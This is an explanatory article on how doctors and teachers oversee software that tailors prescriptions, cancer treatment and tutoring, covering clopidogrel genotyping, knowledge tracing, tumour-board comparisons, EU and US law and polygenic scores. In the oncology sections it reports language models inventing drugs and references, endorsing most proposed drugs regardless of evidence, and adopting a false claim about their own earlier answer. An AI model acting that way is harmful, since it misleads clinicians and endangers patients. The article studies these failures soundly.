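# Human oversight of algorithms that tailor teaching and medical treatment

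## What tailoring by algorithm is and what a human overseer can add

Tailoring by algorithm means using software to choose a medical treatment or a way of teaching for one person, based on data about that person and many others. The software may suggest a drug or dose for a patient, or the next exercise, a hint or extra tuition for a student. Much of this software is decision support, which gives a professional a recommendation, a warning or a draft and leaves the decision to them.

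The argument for leaving the decision to doctors and teachers is that they know things about individuals that no database contains. But they also make mistakes, including about when to trust the software, so their review can make a good recommendation worse. Both arguments are plausible, and their relative weight may well differ between prescribing stroke drugs and teaching algebra.

### A prescription and an exercise

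Suppose a 74-year-old woman has had a minor stroke and her doctor wants to prevent another. Doctors often prescribe clopidogrel, which keeps blood platelets from clumping. The drug becomes active only after liver enzymes, chiefly CYP2C19, convert it, and people inherit different versions of the gene for CYP2C19. Using a patient's gene variants to choose a drug or its dose is called pharmacogenomics.

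*CYP2C19 genotype testing for clopidogrel* (Dello Russo, Frater and colleagues, 2025) sets out how British doctors can use a genetic test when prescribing. A laboratory reads both copies of the patient's gene. This woman has one normal copy and one that yields no working enzyme, which makes her an "intermediate metaboliser". A clinician enters that label in her health record, ideally as a standard code that prescribing software can find years later. For intermediate metabolisers, the guideline suggests considering aspirin with dipyridamole, or ticagrelor with aspirin, instead of clopidogrel.

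The doctor has to see the genetic result while prescribing. Sharma, McDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmacogenetics Clinical Decision Support Systems for Primary Care in England*, designed a prototype with family doctors and pharmacists. It shows the result in the prescribing box, displays a severe warning if the doctor selects an affected drug, and interrupts with a pop-up if the doctor misses or ignores the warning. The doctor still has to choose what to prescribe instead. Ticagrelor causes more bleeding than clopidogrel, so if this patient is frail and often falls, her doctor may rule it out and prescribe aspirin with dipyridamole.

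Some American hospitals already work in roughly this way. *From polygenic risk to digital twins* describes programmes at St. Jude and Vanderbilt University that test patients in advance and alert a physician who orders clopidogrel for someone with two non-working copies of the gene. England is still piloting the idea. Brunton, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing pharmacogenetic-guided prescribing in general practice*, interviewed staff at 20 of the 21 practices in a pilot scheme and found that gene-guided prescribing had not become routine in any of them.

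Now take a boy of 12 who is learning to solve equations with Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system: software that picks exercises and hints for each pupil from a running estimate of what the pupil has mastered. Lynnette makes the estimate by Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that revises, after every answer, the probability that the pupil knows a given skill. Let P be the current estimate, s the chance of a slip (a wrong answer from a pupil who knows the skill) and g the chance of a lucky guess. *BEAGLE* (2026), a paper on simulated learners, gives the arithmetic. After a right answer the estimate becomes

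P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

and after a wrong answer

Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)].

The program then adds a fixed chance that the pupil picked up the skill from the practice itself.

Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*, list the standard settings: a starting estimate of 0.25, a slip rate of 0.1, and guessing and learning rates of 0.2. One right answer raises the boy's estimate from 0.25 to 0.60, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.68. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.99, above the 0.95 threshold at which the program counts a skill as mastered. If he had got the second answer wrong, his estimate would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.37. After updating its estimates, Lynnette by default chooses the hardest problem in its pool, usually the one with the most unmastered skills.

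Unlike the doctor, who decides with a click, the teacher has no single moment of decision. Tutoring software does not usually consult teachers about the order or pace of the work, as Holstein and Aleven (2021) point out in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*. The software presents the next problem, and the teacher walks round the room and steps in where it seems useful. For example, a teacher who notices that a pupil is still practising a skill they have mastered can move the pupil on. In the logs of 164 pupils, Xia and colleagues found that pupils took an average of 18.3 steps on simplifying divisions, 9.8 of them after they had mastered the skill.

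### From database to recommendation

Health records contain diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and some information about what happened afterwards. The simplest way to use them is to look up similar cases. Epic, an American maker of record software, describes a tool that shows a doctor how similar patients responded to the treatments under consideration. A model can also predict how well each option will work. The review *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* describes a neural network that Herzog and colleagues trained on data from 16,917 people newly diagnosed with high blood pressure to predict the most effective combination of drugs after a year. The network outperformed physicians' practice, but its performance was modest and it had not been validated on outside data.

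A look-up table is enough for genomic data when one gene has a large effect, as it does for clopidogrel. But most traits and diseases depend on many variants with very small effects, so researchers add up the statistical associations into a single number, a polygenic score. Morris, Davies and Davey Smith (2020), in *Can education be personalised using pupils' genetic data?*, note that a single variant typically accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation in such a trait, and judge the scores to be of limited use for individual pupils.

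Learning logs record every step a pupil takes, right or wrong, and every request for a hint. Lynnette uses these logs to estimate mastery and then applies a fixed rule. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which a model trained on logs simulates the pupil. The program learns to pick questions that raise the simulated pupil's knowledge, but a real pupil may or may not make the same gain.

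### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

Many of these models predict an outcome: whether a patient will have a stroke, or whether a pupil will fail. A decision needs something else, the treatment effect, which is the difference between a person's outcome with a treatment (or a way of teaching) and the outcome without it. In symbols, the average effect for people with characteristics x is

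τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without. The two quantities can rank people quite differently. Here are three invented pupils and one free place in an after-school maths group.

| Pupil | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Ben | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
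| Chloe | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

A model that predicts failure puts Ana at the top of the list. Yet the place helps Ben five times as much, perhaps because Ana has missed two years of groundwork that one hour a week cannot replace. A school might still give Ana the place because it thinks it owes her more. That is defensible, but it is a choice about fairness that a ranking by risk hides.

Real data show the same pattern. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses an experiment in which some of over 53,000 New York college students received reminders to renew their financial aid. In the 2017 group, 36.5% would have filed on time without reminders. Reminding the half of students least likely to file would have raised this to about 38.5%, a smaller gain than from reminding a random half. Reminding the half with the largest predicted effect would have raised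 it to 41.2%. Text reminders seem to work on students who were already close to filing. Outcome predictions were still useful, because the best rule used each student's predicted chance of filing and gave priority to those in the middle of the range.

The weakest do not always gain least. When Holstein and Aleven gave teachers live information about their pupils, the teachers spent more time with those who had scored lowest on a pre-test, and those pupils gained most. A teacher's attention is a stronger treatment than a text message. Finding out which group benefits from a particular kind of help requires data on that kind of help.

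Medicine has the same distinction. *The High-benefit Approach* contrasts the usual practice of treating everyone above a blood-pressure cut-off intensively with selecting patients by estimated effect. The clopidogrel guideline contains both kinds of number. In a pooled analysis of 15 studies, 12% of patients on clopidogrel with a non-working gene copy had a further stroke, against 5.8% of patients without one. The doctor's decision depends on the effect of changing the drug, which a randomised trial measured among Chinese patients who all had such a copy. Ticagrelor cut strokes from 7.6% to 6%, well short of the halving that the difference in outcome might suggest, while bleeding of any severity rose from 2.5% to 5.3%.

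The effect of a treatment is hard to estimate because nobody sees how the same person would have fared both with and without it. A randomised experiment gets around this by assigning the treatment by chance, so that the people who receive it are similar to those who don't. In historical records the two groups may differ, because doctors had reasons for treating some patients and not others. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* reports a scheme that ranked high-risk American patients by predicted benefit, using a model trained on past records. Such a ranking is reliable only to the extent that the records capture the reasons some patients were treated and others weren't. Experts face the same difficulty. A teacher remembers which pupils failed but never sees how they would have done with different help.

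### What the expert knows and where the expert errs

Private information is what the expert knows about the individual that the database does not record. Dello Russo and colleagues state that their guideline cannot account for every individual factor and ask prescribers to weigh each patient's risks and benefits. For example, omeprazole, a common stomach medicine, blocks the enzyme that activates clopidogrel, so a patient with two normal gene copies can respond like one with none. If she buys omeprazole over the counter, her record shows a normal metaboliser and no problem, but her doctor can ask whether she takes it.

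Holstein and Aleven describe a similar case in a classroom. Their smart glasses, Lumilo, show teachers an icon above the head of any pupil who may need attention. Lumilo once flagged a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher thought this out of character, asked how the pupil was feeling, and learned of a break-up the weekend before. The pupil got permission to take the day off from maths.

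The tutor's calculation shows how such knowledge can change an estimate. Suppose the tutor estimates a 0.92 probability that a pupil knows a skill, and the pupil gets a step wrong on a bad day. With the standard 0.1 chance of a slip, meaning an error despite knowing the skill, the estimate falls to 0.68 and the tutor assigns more practice. A teacher who knows about the bad day might put the chance of a slip at 0.4. The estimate would then fall only to 0.89, because the mistake is much weaker evidence that the pupil doesn't know the skill.

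Experts also add error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) discusses a doctor who does not realise that a recommendation already reflects a test result the doctor has seen. Suppose the result should raise the probability of a disease from 10% to 50%, and the software, using the same result, also reports 50%. A doctor who treats that report as new evidence arrives at 90%. A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and defer to software that lacks an important fact about the patient. The paper defines the net benefit of advice as the value of what it adds to the expert's knowledge, minus the harm from using it badly. The formal conditions for an expert to add value build on that idea.

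Sometimes the expert never looks at the test results. *Clinician Experiences at the Frontier of Pharmacogenomics and Future Directions* mentions a patient who received the antidepressant duloxetine although test results on file showed a severe interaction with the patient's genes. The prescriber's notes did not refer to the results.

### Overrides, reliance and the three-arm comparison

An override is a professional's decision to depart from what the algorithm recommends, and it may rescue a patient or harm one. Over-reliance, which psychologists also call automation bias, means following the algorithm when it is wrong. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting the algorithm when it is right. The duloxetine prescription may have been none of these, because there is no sign that anyone considered the warning, but in a database it would look like an override. The clinicians in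 Sharma and colleagues' workshops wanted the software to require a recorded reason for each override, but they also complained of pop-up fatigue.

It is hard to tell whether a recommendation was right or wrong for a particular person. If the woman with the minor stroke takes aspirin and dipyridamole and has no second stroke, nobody can say whether ticagrelor would have worked as well for her. Researchers can count over-reliance directly in invented cases with known answers, but with real patients and pupils they have to compare groups.

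Augmentation means that the expert with AI does better than the expert alone. Synergy, which Amin and colleagues call complementarity, means that the expert with AI does better than either alone. Synergy is a much harder standard to meet, and testing for it requires a study with three arms.

Suppose that, out of 100 patients, doctors alone give the better drug to 70, software alone to 85, and doctors with the software's advice to 80. A trial comparing doctors with and without the software would correctly show that the software helps, since ten more patients get the better drug. But without a software-alone arm, readers could not tell that five fewer patients got the better drug than if the software had decided alone. If doctors with the software gave the better drug to 90 patients instead, the same trial would again show a benefit, but readers could not tell that the doctors had improved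 on the software. A trial without a doctors-alone arm would show that review does harm in the first case (80 against 85), but not whether either arrangement is better than ordinary care.

Holstein and Aleven randomly assigned 18 classrooms to lessons in which the teacher wore no glasses, glasses without the analytics, or the full Lumilo glasses. Pupils learned most with the full version, which is good evidence for giving teachers the analytics. But every classroom had both a teacher and the Lynnette tutoring software, so the trial doesn't show how much pupils would have learned from either one alone.

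## Designs that give the teacher or doctor a part in the decision

Designs vary in who acts first and in what the expert can change, and these two choices largely determine which mistakes the expert can catch. For example, a doctor can dismiss a warning to avoid clopidogrel, and a teacher can walk past one of Lumilo's icons, which only draws attention to a pupil.

| Design | Who acts first | What the expert can change |
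|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or alert | The software, or the expert if the alert follows an order | Whether to follow it |
| Draft for approval | The software | Any part of the text |
| Attention display | The software | Whom to help, when and how |
| Separate judgements | Both, without seeing each other's answer | Only their own answer; a third person settles disagreements |
| Expert judgement as an input | The expert | What goes in, but usually not what comes out |

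### How each design works and how it fails

With an alert such as the clopidogrel warning, the doctor can change the prescription or leave it. This design relies on the doctor to tell a good warning from a bad one in a few seconds, while the patient waits. Timing also matters, because a doctor who sees a recommendation before thinking about the case has no opinion of their own to compare it with, and one who sees it after choosing a drug may dismiss it as an interruption.

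Some designers go further and let the software decide which cases an expert sees. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, tested this kind of sorting on 500 invented lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. In 60 of them the drug suited the tumour's mutation, but the patient was very frail or had already had many treatments, so an oncologist should review the case first. The team gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, instructions that defined this category, and across eight set-ups the models mislabelled between 83% and 100% of the 60 cases. In one set-up GPT-4o labelled 31 of them fully supported, and a clinic that relied on the label would have skipped the oncologist's review for those patients. A program of fixed rules labelled 56 of the 60 correctly. The same team wrote the rules and the cases, which gives the rules an advantage, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.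 But whichever model sorts the cases, an expert can't correct a mistake in one they never see.

In some designs, the software writes a draft and the expert edits and signs it. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, 2025) describes a version for a German university hospital. Clinicians refine an automatically written question about a patient, a language model answers with a treatment and references, and a panel of experts reviews the answer. The model, Llama 2, was weak, and 17% of its references did not exist. The panel's reviewers judged 48% of the answers to automatic questions either equal to their own recommendation or a plausible alternative, compared with 63% when a clinician wrote the questions. The whole gain came from plausible alternatives. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an expert can help before the draft is written as well as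 after.

Designs in which a person reviews an AI's draft assume that people read a draft as carefully as they would write one. An omitted treatment is harder to spot than a wrong drug name, because the reviewer has to think of it unprompted. Schools face the same problem. Some tutoring services have a human tutor approve each message that an AI writes to a pupil, and a teacher can ask a language model to draft the individualised education programme that American federal law requires for a child in special education. The law assigns that plan to a team that includes the child's parents. A fluent draft with no false statements still defeats the plan's purpose if it would suit any child with the same diagnosis.

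An attention display leaves the choice of action to the expert and assumes that the expert will know what to do on arrival. When someone in trouble sets off no signal, the failure is easy to miss, because a busy teacher may take the absence of an icon as good news. Language models can also direct doctors' attention in hospitals. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a test with 17 patients in which a small model, gemma-3-12b, flagged a scan finding that nobody had yet followed up, and the doctors amended their recommendation.

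In one design, the doctor and the program each choose a treatment separately, and a second doctor reviews the case only if they differ. This keeps the first doctor from relying on the program. How well it works depends on whether the doctor and the program make different mistakes. Suppose each picks the wrong one of two drugs for 10 patients in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second doctor reviews about 18 cases, and about one patient gets the wrong drug without a review because both were wrong. If they tend to be wrong about the same patients, the second doctor might review only ten cases, and five patients would get the wrong drug without a review.

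Finally, the software can treat the expert's judgement as data, combining it with the database to produce the estimate that determines the decision. A tutoring program could, for instance, let a teacher mark that a pupil is having a bad day, and then give that pupil's errors less weight. The design depends on the expert knowing something useful and being able to enter it in a form the software accepts. A pupil's break-up at the weekend, for example, is hard to record in a drop-down menu. Teachers may also learn which entries bring a pupil extra help and fill in the form accordingly. If the software gives the expert's opinion too little weight, the expert may have no later chance to object.

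### A language model with a cancer-gene database

More than 100 approved cancer drugs now act on particular mutations, and oncologists struggle to keep up with the approvals. Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help, which they describe in *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*. They work with Eliezer Van Allen at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, whose group already maintained the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a database that matches approved drugs to mutations and types of cancer. Experts update it monthly or quarterly. Dougherty, in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist’s Assistant*, says its interface is rigid and returns data the oncologist still has to interpret.

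The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation to put a language model between the oncologist and the Almanac. The oncologist types a question in ordinary words, giving the cancer and the mutation. The software searches the Almanac for matching entries and passes them to the model, GPT-4o, with the question. The model uses those entries to write a recommendation, which the oncologist may follow or ignore. The oncologist also acts before the model does, by choosing what to ask and which facts about the patient to mention.

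Jun and colleagues report up to 95% accuracy on invented queries and 93% on about 100 real ones from practising oncologists, so the tool got roughly seven of the real queries wrong. Dougherty reports that when no approved drug existed for a patient, the model sometimes invented one. After Jun adjusted a setting to make the model's output less creative, its answers began to show that there was no approved option. Other errors remain unexplained, and Dana-Farber offers the tool for research only.

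How much the database contributes is less clear. An early version of the paper, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, reports accuracy of 54–69% for the model alone, 73–85% with the Almanac's content as unstructured text, and 91–99% with the same content in structured form. Dougherty reports 85.9–89.3% for GPT-4o alone. The structured database therefore adds more than 20 points by the first set of figures and fewer than ten by the second. The comparison between unstructured and structured text is more useful to a designer. With unstructured text, only 49% of the therapies the tool suggested were correct, so an oncologist would have to reject about half of them and would still do much of the work the tool was meant to save. With structured entries, 80% were correct.

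Some mutations make a tumour resistant to a drug. Imatinib, for example, does not work against cancers with the ABL1 T315I mutation. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) gave ten language models 1,464 cases in which a curated database lists such resistance to the proposed drug. On the main set of cases, models endorsed the drug between 22% and 81% of the time. The highest figure came from a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which also endorsed 82% of the drugs that do work, so it was agreeing with most proposals whether or not the drug worked. When the researchers supplied the correct database entry, strong recommendations of the unsuitable drug fell to between 0.3% and 3.5%.

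This helps tools like Jun's if the entry is correct and the software reads it correctly. One Almanac entry notes that secondary mutations in the gene BRCA1 may cause resistance to a class of drugs that includes olaparib. A program that ignores the word "secondary" will conclude that olaparib is wrong for patients with BRCA1 mutations, the patients it is meant for. Databases also differ. Ashrafi and Daneshjou looked up resistance cases from one database, CIViC, in another, OncoKB. OncoKB had assessments of 175 of them and confirmed resistance in 41. Most of the others were based on weak evidence that CIViC's curators had accepted and OncoKB's had not. A retrieval tool's answer reflects the choices of its database's curators, so an oncologist who checks the answer against the same database will find it confirmed even if it is wrong.

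The person asking can also mislead the model. In cases where a model had correctly stated that the tumour was resistant, Ashrafi and Daneshjou told it that it had concluded the opposite. GPT-4o then endorsed the unsuitable drug 95% of the time. An oncologist could do the same by accident, by misremembering an earlier answer or building a false premise into the question, and the model may then repeat the mistake as advice.

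### What agreement with an expert panel proves

Accuracy on database queries is a narrow test. For patients who have run out of standard treatments, many hospitals turn to a molecular tumour board, a panel of oncologists, pathologists, geneticists and other specialists who match drugs to the tumour's genetics. The work is slow, and a survey of leading Japanese cancer hospitals found that preparing for a weekly meeting took 35 hours. Researchers have therefore compared language models and other software with these boards, usually by counting how often their recommendations agree.

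Early results for the models were poor. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology*, a 2023 paper by Benary, Wang and colleagues, compared the treatment options that four models and one physician suggested for ten invented patients. Board members, who did not know who had written each list, preferred the physician's options in 37 of 43 answers. They also found two useful options that only the models had suggested. One was a hormone-blocking treatment for a salivary gland cancer. The physician had left it out because the file contained no test for the hormone receptor, although cancers with the patient's mutations usually have that receptor.

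Later models came closer to the boards' recommendations but suggested more treatments. Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, used 20 real cases from a board in Augsburg. ChatGPT suggested a median of three treatments per patient, compared with the board's one, and relied more often on weak or preclinical evidence. For a patient with rectal cancer and several mutations, it proposed separate drugs for EGFR, ALK and JAK1, though its answer included the caveat that the EGFR mutation "hasn't been thoroughly studied". It took 15 minutes per case, compared with 35 for oncologists, but sorting the extra suggestions would take up some of the time saved.

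*A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software* (Bando, Naito and colleagues, 2024) reports a Japanese test of QA Commons, a commercial program, on 50 mock cases for which leading physicians had agreed on ideal answers. The program matched those answers 84% of the time, while hospital boards averaged 62% and ranged from 48% to 86%. The boards matched the ideal answers in 88–100% of cases where the evidence for a drug was strong, but in only 18–30% where it was weak.

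The plan for the follow-up study shows how the software could outscore the average board without being better. One group of experts compiles a monthly list of recommended therapies and also writes the answers that count as correct. Genomedia, the company that makes the program, loads the list into QA Commons. A high score would show that the program reliably reproduces the group's opinions, but not that the group is right. Consistency has some value, since a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which hospital's board meets that week. Genomedia staff also co-wrote the paper.

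Tumour boards disagree with one another, so a program's rate of agreement with a board means little unless it is compared with the rate between humans. Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data*, gave boards in Heidelberg and Berlin the same data on 40 patients. Their treatment options overlapped by 66% on average, and they shared only one of the 25 drug combinations that either board recommended. A program that agreed with the Heidelberg board 66% of the time would therefore match it as well as the Berlin board did. Radiotherapy for brain tumours is more settled. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, ChatGPT-4 agreed with the tumour board in 76% of 101 cases, clearly less often than an independent specialist, who agreed in 90%.

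Common treatments inflate the rate at which models agree with doctors. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of liver, pancreatic and bile-duct cancers, models agreed with the decisions from the doctors' meeting about 60–70% of the time. The doctors had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched their choice of treatment type in 72% of cases.

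A model can give good advice even when its agreement with doctors is low. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* covers 242 cases of gynaecological cancer. Agreement between the model and the tumour board was only fair by the usual statistical standard, yet two raters scored the model's recommendations at about 89% and the board's at about 94%. There often seems to have been more than one reasonable treatment. A more serious problem was that, when asked the same question repeatedly, the model gave fully consistent answers in only 37% of cases. A doctor who asks once can't tell whether the model would answer differently the next time.

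An agreement rate doesn't show how often a program is right. Suppose a board chooses the best treatment for 80 patients in 100, and a program agrees with the board on 80. The program might be right about all 100, if it differs from the board only where the board is wrong. Or it might be right about only 60, if it repeats all 20 of the board's mistakes and adds 20 of its own. Expert review can change the treatment only in the 20 cases where the program and the board disagree, so whether review helps depends on which of them is right in those cases. The agreement rate doesn't measure that. For example, the head-and-neck model's rate would be lower because it took the forgotten scan into account.

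Researchers need to know what happened to the patients to find out who was right, and there is little such evidence about the boards' advice. *Determinants Affecting the Clinical Implementation of a Molecularly Informed Molecular Tumor Board* found that 44 of 139 patients received the therapy a board had recommended. In a Portuguese study, *Assessing the Impact of Comprehensive Genomic Profiling on Therapeutic Selection*, targeted drugs controlled the disease in 7 of 11 patients whose cases went to a board and in 23 of 39 whose cases did not. These groups are far too small to show that boards make no difference, and doctors may have sent the harder cases to the boards. Rieke and colleagues found that patients lived longer when they received a treatment both boards had recommended. That might mean that agreement between independent boards is a sign of good advice, but it might equally mean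 that boards agree about the patients whose tumours are easiest to treat.

Tests against written guidelines avoid some of these problems, because the right answer doesn't depend on one panel's decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, put 2,005 cancer-treatment questions to nine models released up to April 2026. For 42% of the questions, no model gave the correct answer. But 419 of the questions came from published cases of colorectal cancer, where the "correct" answer was whatever the treating doctor had done, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. The other 1,586 were drawn from guidelines, and all nine models still got 36% of those wrong, most often because the model had to work out which part of the guideline applied before it could reason from it.

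Zhang and colleagues conclude that software should detect when a case is beyond its ability and pass it to a doctor. The lung-cancer test with GPT-4o suggests that such software is hard to build. They also found that in 3–9% of the questions, a model's reasoning contained the right next step but its final answer was different. Checking for such mismatches is a more modest role for a doctor, who has a chance of catching them only by reading the reasoning as well as the recommendation.

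### A teacher and a tutoring program in one classroom

When pupils use a tutoring program, they work on different exercises at different speeds, and the teacher loses track of them. Kenneth Holstein and Vincent Aleven asked teachers what "superpowers" they would like in such a lesson. The teachers learned a great deal from pupils' faces and posture and did not want a screen that would take their eyes off the room, so the researchers designed Lumilo as a pair of glasses.

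Lumilo shows the teacher a red question mark above a pupil's head when the tutoring program's estimates suggest that the pupil won't master a skill without outside help. The teacher can ignore it, walk over, or call up the skills the pupil is struggling with and examples of recent errors. Visits last 24 seconds on average, after which the pupil goes back to the program.

Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, summarise Holstein's broader account, which he calls hybrid adaptivity. In it, the teacher and the software share four activities: perceiving, interpreting, deciding and acting. With Lumilo, the program records every step by every pupil, which no teacher could, but it cannot detect a pupil with their head on the desk. It can attribute a wrong answer to a weak skill, and the teacher can look at the actual errors and find a deeper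 cause. Holstein and Aleven report that teachers often used examples of pupils' errors to second-guess the program's diagnosis. The program proposes whom to help, and the teacher decides. The program acts by giving hints about the mathematics, while teachers often said nothing mathematical and instead asked "So what should you do next?" or told the pupil they could manage the rest alone.

Holstein and Aleven explain why a teacher might add something here when people in other experiments added nothing. Many of the disappointing experiments, they point out, paired an algorithm with online crowdworkers who had no expertise in the task, so there was no reason to expect them to improve on it. Other experiments gave people too much information. In one that they cite, people who were shown more of a model's inner workings were worse at catching its errors. Lumilo instead shows teachers the pupil's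 work, which they already know how to read.

The researchers also tested teachers' ideas about what would help. They replayed recorded lessons on the computers of an empty classroom while a teacher acted out what they would do. Then they ran four pilot studies with 14 teachers and 304 pupils, tracked which pupils the teachers visited, and changed the display until it seemed to direct teachers to those who most needed help. A hospital could test a new alert with the same unusual care, by checking which patients it makes doctors look at before asking whether the doctors like it.

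Still, the evidence for this division of labour comes from observation and from what teachers said. In the classroom trial, the full glasses helped pupils learn, but the gain could have come from better timing alone rather than from the deeper interpretation. The eight teachers in the trial had all taught middle-school mathematics for at least five years and had used tutoring software before. A new teacher might follow the icons more literally, or be less sure what to say in 24 seconds.

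Lumilo also leaves the choice of exercises to the tutoring program, which Holstein and Aleven note can conflict with the teacher's plans for the class. Viberg and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of education researchers, warn that tutoring systems can reduce teachers' control when designers exclude teachers. One remedy they mention is PromptHive, a tool that lets educators help write the feedback an AI gives to pupils. Teachers can then apply their judgement before any pupil sees the software's work.

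### What the law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on the companies that build the software and the institutions that use it. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital or school to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A school that gives a teacher a high-risk tutoring program but no training in overseeing it would therefore be at fault.

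The Act counts software as high-risk if it evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer a pupil's learning. Programs like Lynnette seem to fit this description. AI in medical devices is high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to education from August 2, 2026 and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for education and August 2, 2028 at the latest for medical devices, so a school or hospital should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

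Article 14 fits a prescribing alert more easily than a tutoring program, because a teacher with 25 pupils cannot review the program's choice of exercise for each of them every minute or so. Viberg and colleagues cite the principle that people should be responsible only for what they can control. For a tutoring program, that might mean letting the teacher set the order of topics or move a pupil on, without claiming that anyone approves each exercise.

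American law regulates some medical software less because a professional can review its recommendations. Under a 2016 statute, decision-support software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

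A tool that shows the database entries behind its answer has a better claim to this exemption than a neural network that outputs only the name of a drug. The exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the reasons for the answer, and does not require evidence that doctors do so in a ten-minute appointment or that patients are better off when they do.

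## How much genomic databases predict about one pupil or one patient

A doctor or teacher who reviews a genetic recommendation has to decide how much to rely on the genetic result. A variant in a single gene can be a good reason to change a prescription, but a score built from a million variants only weakly predicts one child's exam results. The school's existing records usually predict them better.

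### How researchers build a polygenic score

A polygenic score starts with a genome-wide association study. Researchers collect DNA from a very large number of people and read it at hundreds of thousands of places where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each place, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular letter. The researchers test each place separately to see whether people with more copies tend to have more of some trait, after allowing for age, sex and broad patterns of ancestry. With a million tests, the usual 5% standard would produce about 50,000 associations by chance. They therefore count an association only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tests.

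The score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where each x is the number of copies a person carries at one place and each w is a weight taken from the study. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the software adjusts the weights to avoid counting one signal several times. Researchers then test the score on people who took no part in the original study.

In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked for genetic variants associated with years of schooling in 3 million people, most of them customers of the testing company 23andMe. They found 3,952 that passed a strict statistical test, and each copy of the typical one is associated with 1.4 extra weeks of schooling. Variants that fail the test still carry some information, so the main score used more than a million. It explained 12% of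 the variation in schooling among older Americans and 16% in a younger American sample. An earlier study of 1.1 million people had reached 11–13%, so nearly tripling the sample improved accuracy only a little.

Pharmacogenomic predictions can rely on a single gene instead of a sum across many. To advise on clopidogrel, a drug used to prevent strokes, a laboratory tests the gene CYP2C19. Researchers know that patients with a non-working copy activate less of the drug, which is why the same dose protects them less.

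The test still predicts an individual's outcome only loosely, since most patients with a non-working copy of the CYP2C19 gene have no further stroke on clopidogrel. But it helps the doctor with an immediate decision by indicating whether the drug is likely to work properly in that patient. A polygenic score for schooling is not tied to a specific decision of this kind.

### What 16% of the variation means for one pupil

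Suppose a score explains 16% of the variation in some trait, which is near the top of what current scores achieve for schooling or reasoning. The correlation between score and trait is the square root of 0.16, or 0.4. Pupils one standard deviation above average on the score should then be, on average, 0.4 standard deviations above average on the trait. The spread around that forecast is √(1 − 0.16), or about 0.92 standard deviations, so 95% of such pupils fall between −1.4 and +2.2. Any one of them has a 67% chance of being above average on the trait.

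On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the forecast is 106, with a range from 79 to 133. Without DNA data, the forecast would be 100, with a range from 71 to 129. The score raises the forecast by six points and narrows the range by about 8%.

The same score looks far more impressive when results are averaged over large groups. In the younger sample that Okbay and colleagues used, 7% of people in the bottom tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71% in the top tenth. A university could use the score to estimate how many of 10,000 people would graduate, but individuals vary widely at every level of the score, and Okbay and colleagues state that it cannot meaningfully predict one person's schooling.

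### What the school already knows

Morris and colleagues tested whether a genetic score would add anything to the information schools already hold. They linked the DNA of 3,453 children born around Bristol in the early 1990s to their national exam results at ages 7, 11, 14 and 16. They built one score from the 1,271 variants that passed the strict test in the earlier study of schooling, and a second from all the variants.

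| Predictor | Variation in age-16 results explained |
|---|---|
| Score from 1,271 variants | 3.4% |
| Score from all variants | 12.9% |
| Parents' years of education | 19% |
| Parents' socioeconomic position | 21.4% |
| The pupil's own results at 14 | 65.1% |

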